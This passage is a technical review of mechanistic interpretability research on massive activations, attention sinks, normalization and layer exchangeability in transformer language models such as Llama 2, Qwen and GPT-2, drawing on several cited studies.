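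Some models build their massive activations in more than one stage. Qwen2.5 7B has step-up blocks in two layers, and *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same staged growth in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B. Shi and colleagues' claim that each model has a single "massive emergence layer" is therefore too strong as a general rule.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) challenge the quadratic derivation more directly in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. They compared W_gate · h before and after SiLU for first tokens in six models. The derivation assumes that SiLU leaves this vector unchanged, which would make both the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths 1. They judged that only Llama 2 7B comes close.

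| Model | Cosine similarity | Length ratio | Trigger coordinate | Sign that triggers a spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.81 | 310 | Positive |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 | 717 | Positive |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.86 | 0.62 | 894 | Positive |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2 | Negative |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 | 4626 | Negative |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1395 | Negative |

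Mao and colleagues propose that a single coordinate of the normalized input, fixed for each model, controls the spike. In one example from Llama 3.2 1B, coordinate 894 of the first token was 8.8 as it entered the step-up block, while every other coordinate was below 2 in magnitude. To test the coordinate's role, they fed the block random vectors with a few large entries. Swapping the largest entry into coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but swapping it into coordinate 0 or 1742 did not.

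Their derivation keeps the gate. Suppose coordinate i of the input has a large positive value x. Then

F(h) ≈ x² Σⱼ αⱼωⱼ,

where ωⱼ is column j of W_down scaled to length 1. The coefficient αⱼ is W_gate[j,i] · W_up[j,i] times the original length of that column if W_gate[j,i] is positive, and 0 otherwise. In Llama 3.2 1B, one column accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared coefficients. That column has its own largest entries in the spike coordinates, so the output does too. In the other five models, two or three similar columns share the work.

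The two accounts are closer than the dispute suggests, because in both the output grows with the square of a projection. A trigger coordinate is the case where s lies almost along one axis. The difference is that the matrix Uₖ sums over all intermediate entries, including those the gate shuts off. If the sum covers only the entries that stay open, the quadratic form still holds. The gate also fixes the trigger's sign, because reversing h would shut the open entries, even though the formula λₖ(s · h)² gives the same output for h and −h.

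One result fits poorly with the claim that a single coordinate controls the spike. Mao and colleagues overwrote coordinate 894 of the first token in ten sentences and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. Its share was originally 0.89 and stayed there for every value down to −2.5, falling to about 0.46 only at −7.5 or lower. The attention sink therefore survived ordinary values of this coordinate, such as the 0.8 and −0.8 that two other tokens had. Either the rest of the first token's vector can produce a spike without this coordinate, or a much smaller spike is enough for a sink.

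The trigger also matters for stitching below the step-up block. In Llama 2 7B, the trigger is in coordinate 310 and produces spikes in coordinates 1415 and 2533. A map into layer 1 or 2 that was accurate on average but distorted coordinate 310 could leave the upper layers without their usual spikes.

### From a spike to an attention sink

Every attention block in the middle of the model receives a normalized copy of the spike token, with moderate values in the spike coordinates and values near zero elsewhere. After normalization, different spike tokens are almost the same vector, as the small angles between them in Llama 2 7B would suggest. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the tokens' directions still varied before the step-up block.

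A head multiplies this near-constant vector by its key matrix, so the spike token's key is nearly constant too. The keys of different spike tokens typically span only one or two dimensions, far fewer than the 128 in each head of Llama 2 7B. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the spike token's key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. The spike token then gets a higher attention score from almost every query, whatever the text, and becomes an attention sink. In other heads, the queries are about equally close to both kinds of key, and no sink forms.

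One token can receive most of the attention without an enormous gap in scores, because attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score. For example, a token that scores 10 points above each of 1,000 others receives about 96% of the attention.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether the spike causes the sink in Llama 3 8B. They removed only the first layer's feed-forward output at the BOS token. The BOS token's norm then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms, and the share of heads in the affected layers that gave it at least 0.3 of their attention on average fell from 85–100% to zero. *House of Cards* places the origin of this model's spike one layer later. The two studies may count layers differently, or the removal may have worked by changing the input to the step-up block.

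These models therefore probably use spikes to build sinks, but other means are possible. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with different normalization, the models had strong sinks but only small spikes.

### What attention sinks are for

Attention sinks are widespread. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other common models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads. There are several explanations of what sinks achieve.

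The first view extends Sun, Chen and colleagues' conclusion that massive activations act as biases. On this view, an attention sink supplies a constant that an attention head can add to its output.

Another view is that sinks let a head do nothing. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head must attend to something even when no token is relevant. Sink tokens tend to have unusually small value vectors, so attending to them adds almost nothing to the stream. Such small vectors are hard to reconcile with sinks supplying a large constant bias, though they could still supply a small one. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the strength of sinks in the middle and late layers depends on the prompt, as one would expect if heads are active only when the prompt contains something relevant to them. Sinks also nearly vanished when Sun, Canziani and colleagues gave each head a gate that could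 reduce its output depending on the current token.

Barbero and colleagues proposed in 2025 that attention sinks prevent over-mixing. Attention averages information across tokens, and many rounds of averaging could make all the tokens' vectors alike. Attention to the first token slows this down. The proposal describes how sinks benefit the whole stack of layers. It is compatible with the do-nothing view, which describes how they benefit a single head, because a head that adds nothing to a token's vector also mixes in nothing from other tokens.

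Sun, Canziani and colleagues give a more specific version, in which sinks help some heads concentrate on nearby text by absorbing attention that would otherwise go to distant tokens. When they trained a model with roughly the first thousand positions of each sequence left out of the loss, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to 13%, with no change in perplexity. The largest activation, however, rose from 3,818 to 38,470. Larger activations don't always mean more sinks, so a stitching study would have to measure the two separately.

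### Sinks and compression

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues connect spikes to a third phenomenon, the compression valley. In the middle layers of many models, most of the total squared length of the token vectors lies along very few directions. They prove that a large enough spike always causes this compression.

Stack the vectors of a text as the rows of a matrix X. The squared largest singular value of X, σ₁², is the largest total squared projection of the rows onto any single direction. One candidate is the direction of the spike token's own vector x₀. Let M be the squared length of x₀ and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other vectors. The spike token contributes M to the total, and the others contribute some fraction α of R, depending on how closely they align with x₀. Therefore

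σ₁² ≥ M + αR,

and the top direction's share of the total squared length is at least (c + α)/(c + 1), where c = M/R. If a text has 1,000 ordinary tokens and a spike token 100 times as long as each of them, then c = 10, and one direction holds at least 91% of the total.

In six models from 410 million to 8 billion parameters, the spike, the sinks and the compression appeared at about the same depth. Between layers, changes in the BOS token's norm had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy, which is low when few directions dominate. The correlation with sinks was weaker, at 0.58. In Llama 3 8B, the removal that eliminated the sinks also raised the lowest entropy from 0.02 bits to between 0.4 and 0.5.

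From these results, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues developed a theory they call Mix-Compress-Refine. In this theory, roughly the first 20% of layers mix information between tokens. The next layers, up to about 85% of depth, compress it while attention sinks limit further mixing, and the rest refine each token's prediction. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) found the same three phases in a separately trained baseline model, but no clear compression valley in models with gated attention.

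The theorem shows less than the name "compress" suggests. Its bound applies to the whole matrix X, including the spike token, and holds even if the other tokens' vectors remain as varied as before. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also found that simple classifiers trained on each layer's vectors worked best at 25–75% of depth. This is separate evidence that the middle layers differ in function, but it doesn't show that the spike caused the difference.

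They also describe the end of the life cycle differently from Sun, Canziani and colleagues. In their models, the BOS token's norm levels off or falls in the late layers, while the norms of ordinary tokens rise sharply, starting as early as 40–60% of the way through the network. The ratio of the BOS norm to the others drops from over 1,000 to under 10. Cancellation by step-down blocks and growth in the other tokens' norms can both lower this ratio, and their relative contributions probably vary between models.

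### How spikes develop in training

Spikes are absent when training starts. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) tracked them through the saved checkpoints of nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median in each layer. By the end of training, this ratio reached 83 in the smallest model and 3,200 in the largest.

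In the first few and last few layers, the ratio typically rose quickly, peaked and then declined. In the middle layers, it was still rising slowly when training ended. One formula fitted both patterns:

f(t) = A · e^(−λx) · log(x) + K, with x = γt + t₀,

where t is the training step and the other five symbols are constants fitted for each layer. The average R² across 188 layers was 0.984, where 1 is a perfect fit. The curve is a good description, but Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues had no theory for its shape, and five free constants make a smooth curve fairly easy to fit.

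It is puzzling that the values grow so large in a pre-norm model, since every block discards the length of its input. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, found a possible explanation in the backward pass, the stage of training that calculates gradients, which measure how each vector affects the loss and determine how the weights change. If token t gives the sink an attention weight of aₜ, the gradient at the sink's value vector is Σₜ aₜgₜ, where gₜ is the gradient at the head's output for token t. When thousands of tokens attend to one sink, their gradients add up there. In six models, the gradient at the first token's normalized attention input was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens.

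A large vector reduces this pressure because RMSNorm scales the gradient roughly in proportion to 1/RMS(h) on the backward pass, so a token with a huge norm passes little of the excess to earlier layers. On this account, attention sinks cause spikes to grow during training, even though the spikes produce the sinks in the finished model.

Chen, Lin and Yao tested the idea by weakening the gradients that flow through small value vectors, such as those of sink tokens. In one version of the test, they changed only the gradients, not the forward computation. A model with 300 million parameters trained this way still developed strong sinks, but its spikes were much smaller. This is good evidence that gradient pressure contributes to spikes, though it comes only from Llama-style models of up to a billion parameters.

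The explanation concerns the length of the whole vector, so it can't account for why the growth is concentrated in a few coordinates. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) studied that question in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, using Pythia checkpoints and small models of their own. In a model with 51 million parameters, they removed large coordinates one at a time. The gradient at the sink token changed in inverse proportion to the token's RMS whichever coordinate they removed, so the largest coordinate was one of several contributors.

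McClendon and colleagues attribute the persistence of the large coordinates partly to the optimizer. Weight decay shrinks all weights, and the raw gradients on the weights that write to these coordinates are far too small to offset it. AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimizer, divides each weight's update by a running measure of its past gradients, which enlarges small but persistent gradients. With this scaling, the updates grow the weights faster than decay shrinks them for the large coordinates, but not for random ones. This fits with Anthropic's work, which provisionally attributes special coordinates to Adam. In the 51-million-parameter model, the peak size of the spikes was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay setting.

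### Does the random seed decide which coordinates win?

It does in the models tested so far. McClendon and colleagues compared training runs with the same architecture and data but different random seeds, and listed the sink token's three largest coordinates in each.

| Model | Seed | Three largest coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia-410M | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
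| Pythia-410M | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |
| 51M model | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| 51M model | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |

None of these coordinates appears in all three Pythia runs, and the two smaller runs share only coordinate 399. The second BERT-base also had different outlier dimensions from the first.

In Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw spikes, sinks and compression emerge together early in training, around step 1,000 of 143,000. In Pythia-410M, the final top three coordinates were already the largest by about step 4,000. Their share of the sink token's squared length grew from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end of training. The three coordinates are also partly redundant. At step 16,000, removing one of them lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08. McClendon and colleagues could not explain why some large coordinates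 stay large while others with similar support from the optimizer shrink.

An affine map can correct for different coordinates, but McClendon and colleagues found that the layer where the spike first appears and the position of the sink token can also change with the seed. At the same layer, two runs of the same design may therefore have spikes on different tokens, or only one run may have a spike.

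## What does normalization do to a stream that contains outliers?

Normalization divides every coordinate of a stream by the same number, and a large enough spike almost completely determines that number. So if only one of two streams has a spike, their normalized copies differ in every coordinate, including those without a spike.

### A worked example

Take RMSNorm without its learned scales and a vector of 4,096 coordinates, the width of Llama 2 7B. Suppose one entry is 1,000 and each of the others is 1 or −1. The divisor is

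RMS(h) = √((1,000² + 4,095 · 1²) / 4,096) ≈ 15.7.

After normalization, the spike is about 64 and the ordinary entries are about 0.064. Without the spike, the divisor would be 1, so the spike makes the ordinary entries about 16 times smaller.

A normalized vector has length √d, here 64, so no entry can exceed 64. Sun, Canziani and colleagues prove the √d limit for any width. A spike of 10,000 would also come out at about 64, but the ordinary entries would shrink to 0.0064. Smaller outliers shrink the other entries much less, by about 1% for an outlier of 10 and 29% for one of 64.

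Now suppose that a stitch carries this vector into another layer and gets only the spike wrong.

| Spike delivered by the stitch | Spike after RMSNorm | Ordinary entries after RMSNorm | Error in ordinary entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (correct) | 63.9 | 0.064 | None |
| 900 | 63.8 | 0.071 | 11% too large |
| 1,100 | 63.9 | 0.058 | 9% too small |
| 0 (omitted) | 0 | 1.0 | About 16 times too large |

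If the spike is 10% too small, its normalized value hardly changes, but the ordinary entries become about 11% too large. This matters little to an attention head that uses the token as a sink, because the head depends mainly on the direction of the whole vector, which turns by only 0.4 degrees. Omitting the spike would turn the vector by 86 degrees and probably destroy the sink. The 11% error matters more to a block that gives the spike coordinate almost no weight, because it changes the strength of nearly everything the block receives.

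A small error could do more harm near the end of the model, where a step-down block cancels the spike. The error barely changes that block's input, so the block still writes about −1,000. If the stitch delivered 900 instead of 1,000, −100 would remain, and the ordinary entries of the next normalized copy would be about half their proper size. This prediction comes from arithmetic, not measurement.

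### Why length still matters

Normalization discards length, so a stitch that doubles a vector doesn't change what the next block computes. But the block adds its output to the raw stream, where length matters. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to a stream of length 100 turns the stream by 5.7 degrees. If the stream is twice as long, the same addition turns it by 2.9 degrees. The first block after a stitch can therefore compute the correct output while every later block receives a stream in which that output is too small relative to the rest.

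The norm of an ordinary token's stream usually grows with depth. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, it grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. The first token's norm instead grows very fast in the early layers.

One proposed explanation is based on the fact that blocks receive only normalized copies of the stream. To erase an old contribution, a block would have to write its exact opposite, which is difficult because normalization removes information about the contribution's true size. It is easier to write each new contribution 4.5% larger, which makes the old ones relatively smaller. Step-down blocks can still cancel spikes because a first token's vector is nearly constant, so the blocks' weights can store the value to subtract.

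The weights of GPT-2 XL support part of this account. The matrices that determine what attention heads write grow at about the same rate as the stream. Feed-forward outputs for random inputs of a standard size also grow at this rate between layers 30 and 43. The growth therefore seems to be built into the weights, but its purpose is still a conjecture.

In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and also found growing norms. The growth was especially steep in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Normalization reduced the spread of the norms by a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the model.

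Passing GPT-2 XL's residual stream unchanged from layer 10 to layer 30 would give layer 30 vectors about 2.4 times too short. Layer 30 normalizes its input, so the shorter length would not affect its output. But that output and those of later layers would then be about 2.4 times too large relative to the older content in the stream. Multiplying the stream by a constant would correct this for ordinary tokens, but the first token would need a different constant.

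### Mapping before or after normalization

Write N(h) = h / RMS(h) for RMSNorm without its scales, and let the stitch be T(h) = P · h + b. Applying the map first gives

N(Ph + b) = (Ph + b) / RMS(Ph + b),

while normalizing first gives

P · N(h) + b = (Ph + RMS(h) · b) / RMS(h).

The two formulas have different divisors and give the offset b different weights. In the second formula, the weight of b relative to Ph is nearly 16 times as large for the example's spike token as for a token whose RMS is 1. The two formulas give the same result for every vector if b is zero and P is orthogonal.

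Mapping and normalizing in different orders can give different results even without an offset. Suppose P halves the spike coordinate and leaves the rest alone. Mapping first reduces the spike to 500, and RMSNorm then returns about 63 for the spike and 0.13 for the ordinary entries. Normalizing first gives 32 and 0.064. The two vectors point in the same direction but differ in length by a factor of two. For a token with no spike, the order makes no difference.

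*DOTResize* (2025), a method that shrinks models by merging neurons, faces the same obstacle because it uses general invertible matrices. It splits each matrix into two factors, applying an orthogonal one before RMSNorm and the remaining one after.

Rotating outliers away doesn't prevent the shrinkage. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates the stream to remove outliers so that a model can run in 4-bit arithmetic. A rotation could spread the spike of 1,000 across 4,096 entries of about 16 each, but it wouldn't change the vector's length. The divisor would still be 15.7, so normalization would shrink everything else the vector carries by the same factor.

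A stitch fitted to raw vectors has to reproduce their lengths, and its output can go directly into the receiving stream. Fitting to normalized vectors is easier in one respect, because all tokens then have the same length and a spike token can't dominate the fit by its size. But normalization discards the original lengths, so the stitch must supply new ones for later additions to the stream to have the right effect.

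The order also matters when only the sending model has a spike. A matrix applied before normalization can remove the spike by ignoring one coordinate, and the receiving model's RMSNorm then gives the ordinary entries their usual size. If the matrix is applied after normalization, those entries are already 16 times too small at the spike token but correct at other tokens. No single matrix can enlarge them at one token only, so the error remains unless a second normalization follows.

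### How each layer reads the stream

LayerNorm involves one more step, as a formula in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) makes explicit. In the notation used here, it is

LayerNorm(h) = G · N(Mh) + c, with M = I − (1/d) · **11**ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and **1** is the vector whose entries are all 1. The matrix M subtracts the mean and is the same in every layer. The diagonal matrix G holds the learned scales and c is the learned offset, and each LayerNorm has its own.

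M deletes the part of h that points along **1**, and Gupta and colleagues stress that the learned scales and offset can't recover it. Adding 5 to every coordinate of h therefore has no effect on what a LayerNorm block receives, though it does change the input to an RMSNorm block. A stitch from a LayerNorm model into an RMSNorm model should drop this component, which the first model's blocks never used.

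In practice, subtracting the mean usually removes little. Gupta and colleagues found that the vectors in all seven models, which included both types, were on average nearly perpendicular to **1**. That average covers a million tokens, so it could hide a different pattern at the few spike tokens. In the worked example, the spike alone raises the mean by 0.24, so subtracting the mean would shift every ordinary entry by about a quarter of its size unless other coordinates balanced the spike.

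The learned scales make a larger difference between layers. Without them, all normalized vectors would lie on a sphere. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) shows that LayerNorm's outputs lie on the intersection of a hyperplane and an ellipsoid whose shape depends on the scales. Gupta and colleagues also measured the angle between each vector and its normalized copy, and found a characteristic, non-trivial rotation at each layer. Dividing by the RMS doesn't change a vector's direction, so in the Llama models this rotation must come from the scales.

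The size of a stitching error therefore depends on which layer reads it. A scale of 0.004 turns a normalized spike of 64 into 0.26, while a scale of 1 leaves it at 64. Every later layer also reads the stitched stream, so an error that one layer's scale nearly removes may be large in the next layer.

### Do outliers exist to rescale the other coordinates?

The outlier causes normalization to shrink all the other entries, and a scale of 0.004 at the outlier's coordinate then almost erases the outlier itself, so the block receives a much weaker input. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that outliers serve to produce this effect, which they call outlier-driven rescaling.

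They put a limit on the strength of the normalized vector. Let r be the outlier's share of the vector's length, and suppose that its learned scale is at most ε times the largest scale, g_max. Then

RMS(output) ≤ g_max · √((1 − r²) + ε²r²).

When ε is small, the bound falls as the outlier grows. In the worked example, where ε = 0.004 and g_max = 1, the bound is 0.064. A model can therefore adjust one coordinate to scale all the others up or down.

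Qiu and colleagues apply the idea to both attention sinks and outlier dimensions, which they call residual sinks. Softmax, which makes attention weights sum to one, is also a normalization, and a sink token with a small value vector weakens a head's output in a similar way. In a mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion parameters, coordinate 304 was large at nearly every token. Its learned scales differed from those of other coordinates in all layers, falling as low as 0.004 where most were close to 1.

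Unlike in Llama 2, outlier dimensions and massive activations can occur in the same coordinate. Coordinate 1423 of Qwen3-235B-A22B exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is unusually large at most others. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with a learned sink built into its attention, has outlier dimensions but no massive activations.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether models need the rescaling by training versions of a 2-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens. The standard version's activations peaked at 6,000, and its final loss was 1.964. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a rise of 0.01 means about 1% more perplexity. Capping activations at 1,000 raised the loss to 1.970, and capping them at 100 or less made training diverge.

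The evidence on outlier dimensions comes mainly from models with gated attention, which have weaker sinks and massive activations:

| Change to the gated-attention model | Peak activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Cap activations at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Multiply the stream by learned scales before RMSNorm | 640 | 1.954 |
| Add a learned gate after RMSNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

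The last two changes give the model other ways to rescale. Scales applied before RMSNorm can enlarge a coordinate just for calculating the divisor, so the stream doesn't need to contain a large value. A gate multiplies each normalized entry by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. Both changes shrank the outliers without harming the model, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the differences in loss are small. Capping the outliers at 10 raised the loss by only 0.003, so this model hardly needed large values once its attention had a gate.

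Qiu and colleagues also replaced normalization with Dynamic Tanh, a function that squashes each coordinate separately, so that no coordinate can rescale another. The peak activation fell to 73, but the loss rose to 2.216. In the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, Dynamic Tanh cut the peak from 3,818 to 153 without raising perplexity, which went from 10.1 to 10.0. An extra RMSNorm on each block's output cut the peak to 520 and lowered perplexity to 9.8.

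The conflict may come partly from the learning rate, which sets the size of training steps. Qiu and colleagues used 0.0043 for the standard model but had to lower it to 0.0005 to get the Dynamic Tanh version to train, so some of that version's higher loss may come from slower learning. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their standard model at 0.0003. Outlier-driven rescaling may mainly help keep training stable at high learning rates. Qiu and colleagues say they did not investigate why rescaling helps training.

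If the hypothesis is right, an outlier dimension sets the scale of the other coordinates after normalization, so a stitch that reproduces it inaccurately rescales them at almost every token. An error in a massive activation does this only at the few spike tokens.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Researchers can also study what normalization does by removing it from a trained model. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) replaced the standard deviation σ in each LayerNorm of GPT-2 Small with a constant, which makes the operation affine. Replacing every σ at once broke the model irreparably, but replacing them one LayerNorm at a time, with further training on about 500 million tokens in total, worked.

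The first token and the end-of-text token have a much larger σ than the others, so Heimersheim initially gave them a separate constant and removed it towards the end. The final model had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a control that had the same further training but kept LayerNorm. On The Pile, a more varied collection of texts, the gap was 0.05. Heimersheim estimated that shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters would raise the loss by about as much.

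*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) gradually removed all the chosen LayerNorms at the same time instead of one by one. The table gives the losses on web text.

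| GPT-2 model | LayerNorm kept | All removed (Baroni and colleagues) | All but the last removed (Kanavalau and colleagues) | All removed (Kanavalau and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

The drop in performance is small, but Baroni and colleagues found that longer training did not eliminate it. Their version of GPT-2 XL also had very high loss on a few sequences from The Pile, which raised its average loss on that dataset to 130, although its median loss was close to the original model's.

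Removing LayerNorm nearly eliminated the first token's unusually large norm. In the original GPT-2 Medium, that norm jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. In the version without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer. Part of the training objective penalized differences in σ between tokens, which would encourage this change, but Baroni and colleagues also saw it in runs without the penalty.

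The attention sinks mostly remained. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. GPT-2 can therefore keep many of its sinks without a huge first-token norm, which is consistent with the evidence from models trained with other kinds of normalization.

The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. GPT-2 normally has a few "confidence neurons" in its last feed-forward block, which lengthen the stream vector without favouring any particular next token. The final LayerNorm then divides by a larger number, so the predictions become less certain. Disabling these neurons increased the loss of the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect on the version without LayerNorm. The original model clearly uses normalization to rescale the rest of its stream, but it does so through a few neurons near its output rather than the outliers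 studied by Qiu and colleagues.

According to Kanavalau and colleagues, the final normalization also stops a model from lowering its loss simply by lengthening its last vector. Without the normalization, training keeps increasing that length whenever the model already ranks the correct token first. They prevented this with a penalty that held the length near a fixed target.

If normalization were replaced with division by a constant, an affine map could absorb that step, and fitting the map before or after it would make little difference. But errors in the length of the stream vector would then affect the blocks. For example, a stitch that doubled the stream would double the input to the next block.

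GPT-2 may also be an unusually easy case, because it hardly depends on its massive activations. Llama 2 7B does depend on them, and might not adapt as readily to a fixed divisor. Kanavalau and colleagues did not test their method on models with the large outliers common in modern language models.

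## Why can the first and last layers not be exchanged with the others?

Language models usually still work when a middle layer is removed or exchanged, but not when this is done to the first layer, and often not when it is done to the last few. Massive activations may be the reason, because an early layer, called the step-up layer, adds them to the residual stream and a late layer removes them. The outer layers may also do work that no other layer can do. Massive activations explain the damage well at the step-up layer, but poorly at the very first and very last layers.

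### Skipping, swapping and reordering layers

Sun, Pickett and colleagues ran the widest range of tests, mostly on Llama 2 7B. Besides skipping and swapping single layers, they changed a run of middle layers at once and tested the model on science questions, common sense, arithmetic problems and word prediction. Running the layers side by side on the same input and averaging the results did less harm than leaving them out, and reversing their order did even less. Putting them in a random order was among the least harmful changes. A layer can therefore still contribute usefully when its input comes from an unusual depth.

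Arithmetic was among the tasks where performance fell most. In one example, a model with some layers running in parallel set up a problem about the price of clothes correctly but calculated 16.50 × 3 as 50.50. Results for Mistral 7B were similar to those for Llama 2 7B. Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order.

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. After changes to the middle layers, the models kept 72–95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token, and swaps did less harm than deletions. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in all eight models, and their predictions became spread over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in some models, but GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same.

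### Two tests, two verdicts

Garcia's replacement and interchange tests can give opposite results for the same pair of layers. Both tests measure the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the altered model and those of the original, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The replacement distance is the larger of the two average divergences from copying each layer over the other. Garcia counts a pair as at least conditionally similar if this distance is below 0.10.

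| Model | Pairs tested | Similar by replacement | Similar by interchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 (neighbours) | 27 | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66 (up to 3 layers apart) | 3 | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 102 (up to 3 layers apart) | 0 | 18 |

In Qwen3-8B, the replacement test finds no layer that can replace a nearby one, while the interchange test finds 18 pairs of layers that can be swapped with little effect. The two tests agree in GPT-2 Medium. The disagreement develops during training. Between neighbouring layers of Pythia-1.4B, the replacement distance exceeded the interchange distance by 0.03 on average at the start of training and by 0.40 at the end.

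In GPT-2 Medium, 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs had a replacement distance below 0.10, and the exception was the first two layers, at 2.60. Garcia also writes that every pair involving the first or last layer exceeds 2.0, but by the first count the last two layers are below 0.10. The lower figure fits better with Lad and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 tolerates a swap of its last two layers, although they tested interchange, not replacement.

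### BERT's first and last layers

*Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (Zhao, Pascual and colleagues, 2021) reports a partial exception, found by swapping every possible pair of layers in the 12-layer BERT-base. The intact model scored 80.1% on part of the MNLI test, and swapping neighbouring layers lowered accuracy by about 2 points on average. Swapping layers farther apart generally did more harm, but the trend reversed for layers more than nine apart. Accuracy was 62% after swapping layers 1 and 11, and 70% after swapping layers 1 and 12.

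These losses are still large, but smaller than expected given the distance between the two layers. Zhao and colleagues concluded that BERT's first and last layers are remarkably similar, perhaps because both are close to the words.

BERT's design may also matter. Unlike a pre-norm model, BERT normalizes the stream itself after each block, so a spike can't pass through dozens of blocks unaltered. Its two outlier dimensions have unusual LayerNorm weights consistently across layers, so its first and last layers probably differ less from the others in this respect than Llama 2's do.

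Zhao and colleagues also investigated why layers can be exchanged. Removing parts of BERT stopped it from training properly, so they used small image networks that recognized handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy. Swapping neighbouring layers reduced a plain network's accuracy to chance, and adding layer normalization didn't help. Adding skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output as the residual stream does, made the same swaps almost harmless. This suggests that layers are exchangeable mainly because they all add to one running sum.

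### What happens to a spike when layers move

Suppose someone removes layers 10 to 12 of a model. Layer 13 then receives the stream without what those three layers would have added. *Ghosted Layers* (2026) calls the average of this difference the boundary activation gap and inserts one fitted layer at that point to close it.

Middle blocks barely change the spike coordinates, so the spike stays almost intact when those blocks are missing. But if the step-up layer is missing, the first token lacks the entire spike. Every later layer up to the step-down then receives that token without the spike, and attention heads that used the token as a sink may no longer be able to.

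Swapping the step-up layer with the next layer should do less harm, because the spike then appears only one layer late. Swapping it with the previous layer is riskier, because the step-up block responds only to a vector that points in its trigger direction, and earlier attention blocks turn the first token's vector that way. For the same reason, removing layer 1 of Llama 2 7B could prevent layer 2 from producing a spike.

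A step-down layer causes a different problem when it is moved to the middle. The normalized spike token is almost the same vector at every depth between the step-up and the step-down, so the moved layer should respond to it and cancel the spike too early, leaving the layers that follow without one.

In Llama 2 7B, the step-down layer would probably write little if it moved below the step-up layer. The step-down block is also a quadratic amplifier, which needs the right input to produce a large output, and the stream would not yet contain a spike. It might still write a large negative value, which would then have nothing to cancel.

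If a step-down layer is removed rather than moved, the uncancelled spike should do little harm, because the first token's vector can affect other tokens only through later attention blocks. In Llama 3 8B, the step-down is the feed-forward block of the last layer, so no attention block follows it, and an uncancelled spike would spoil only the prediction made at the first token. In Llama 2 7B, the step-down is in layer 31 of 32, so only one attention block would process the leftover spike. The missing cancellation therefore can't be the main reason why models need their last layers.

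### Is a missing spike enough to break a model?

In some models, zeroing the massive activations destroys the predictions even with every layer in place. Owen and colleagues' table shows this for Llama 2 7B.

Shi and colleagues tried a cruder change in a version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned to follow instructions. From layer 7 on, they set the first token's input to every attention block to zero. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 53.8% to 27.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When they fine-tuned the model with this input still set to zero, accuracy reached 52.4%, so later layers can be trained to work without this token. The damage also depended on the task. A version fine-tuned on arithmetic word problems scored 20.9% on them with the input set to zero and 20.3% with it intact.

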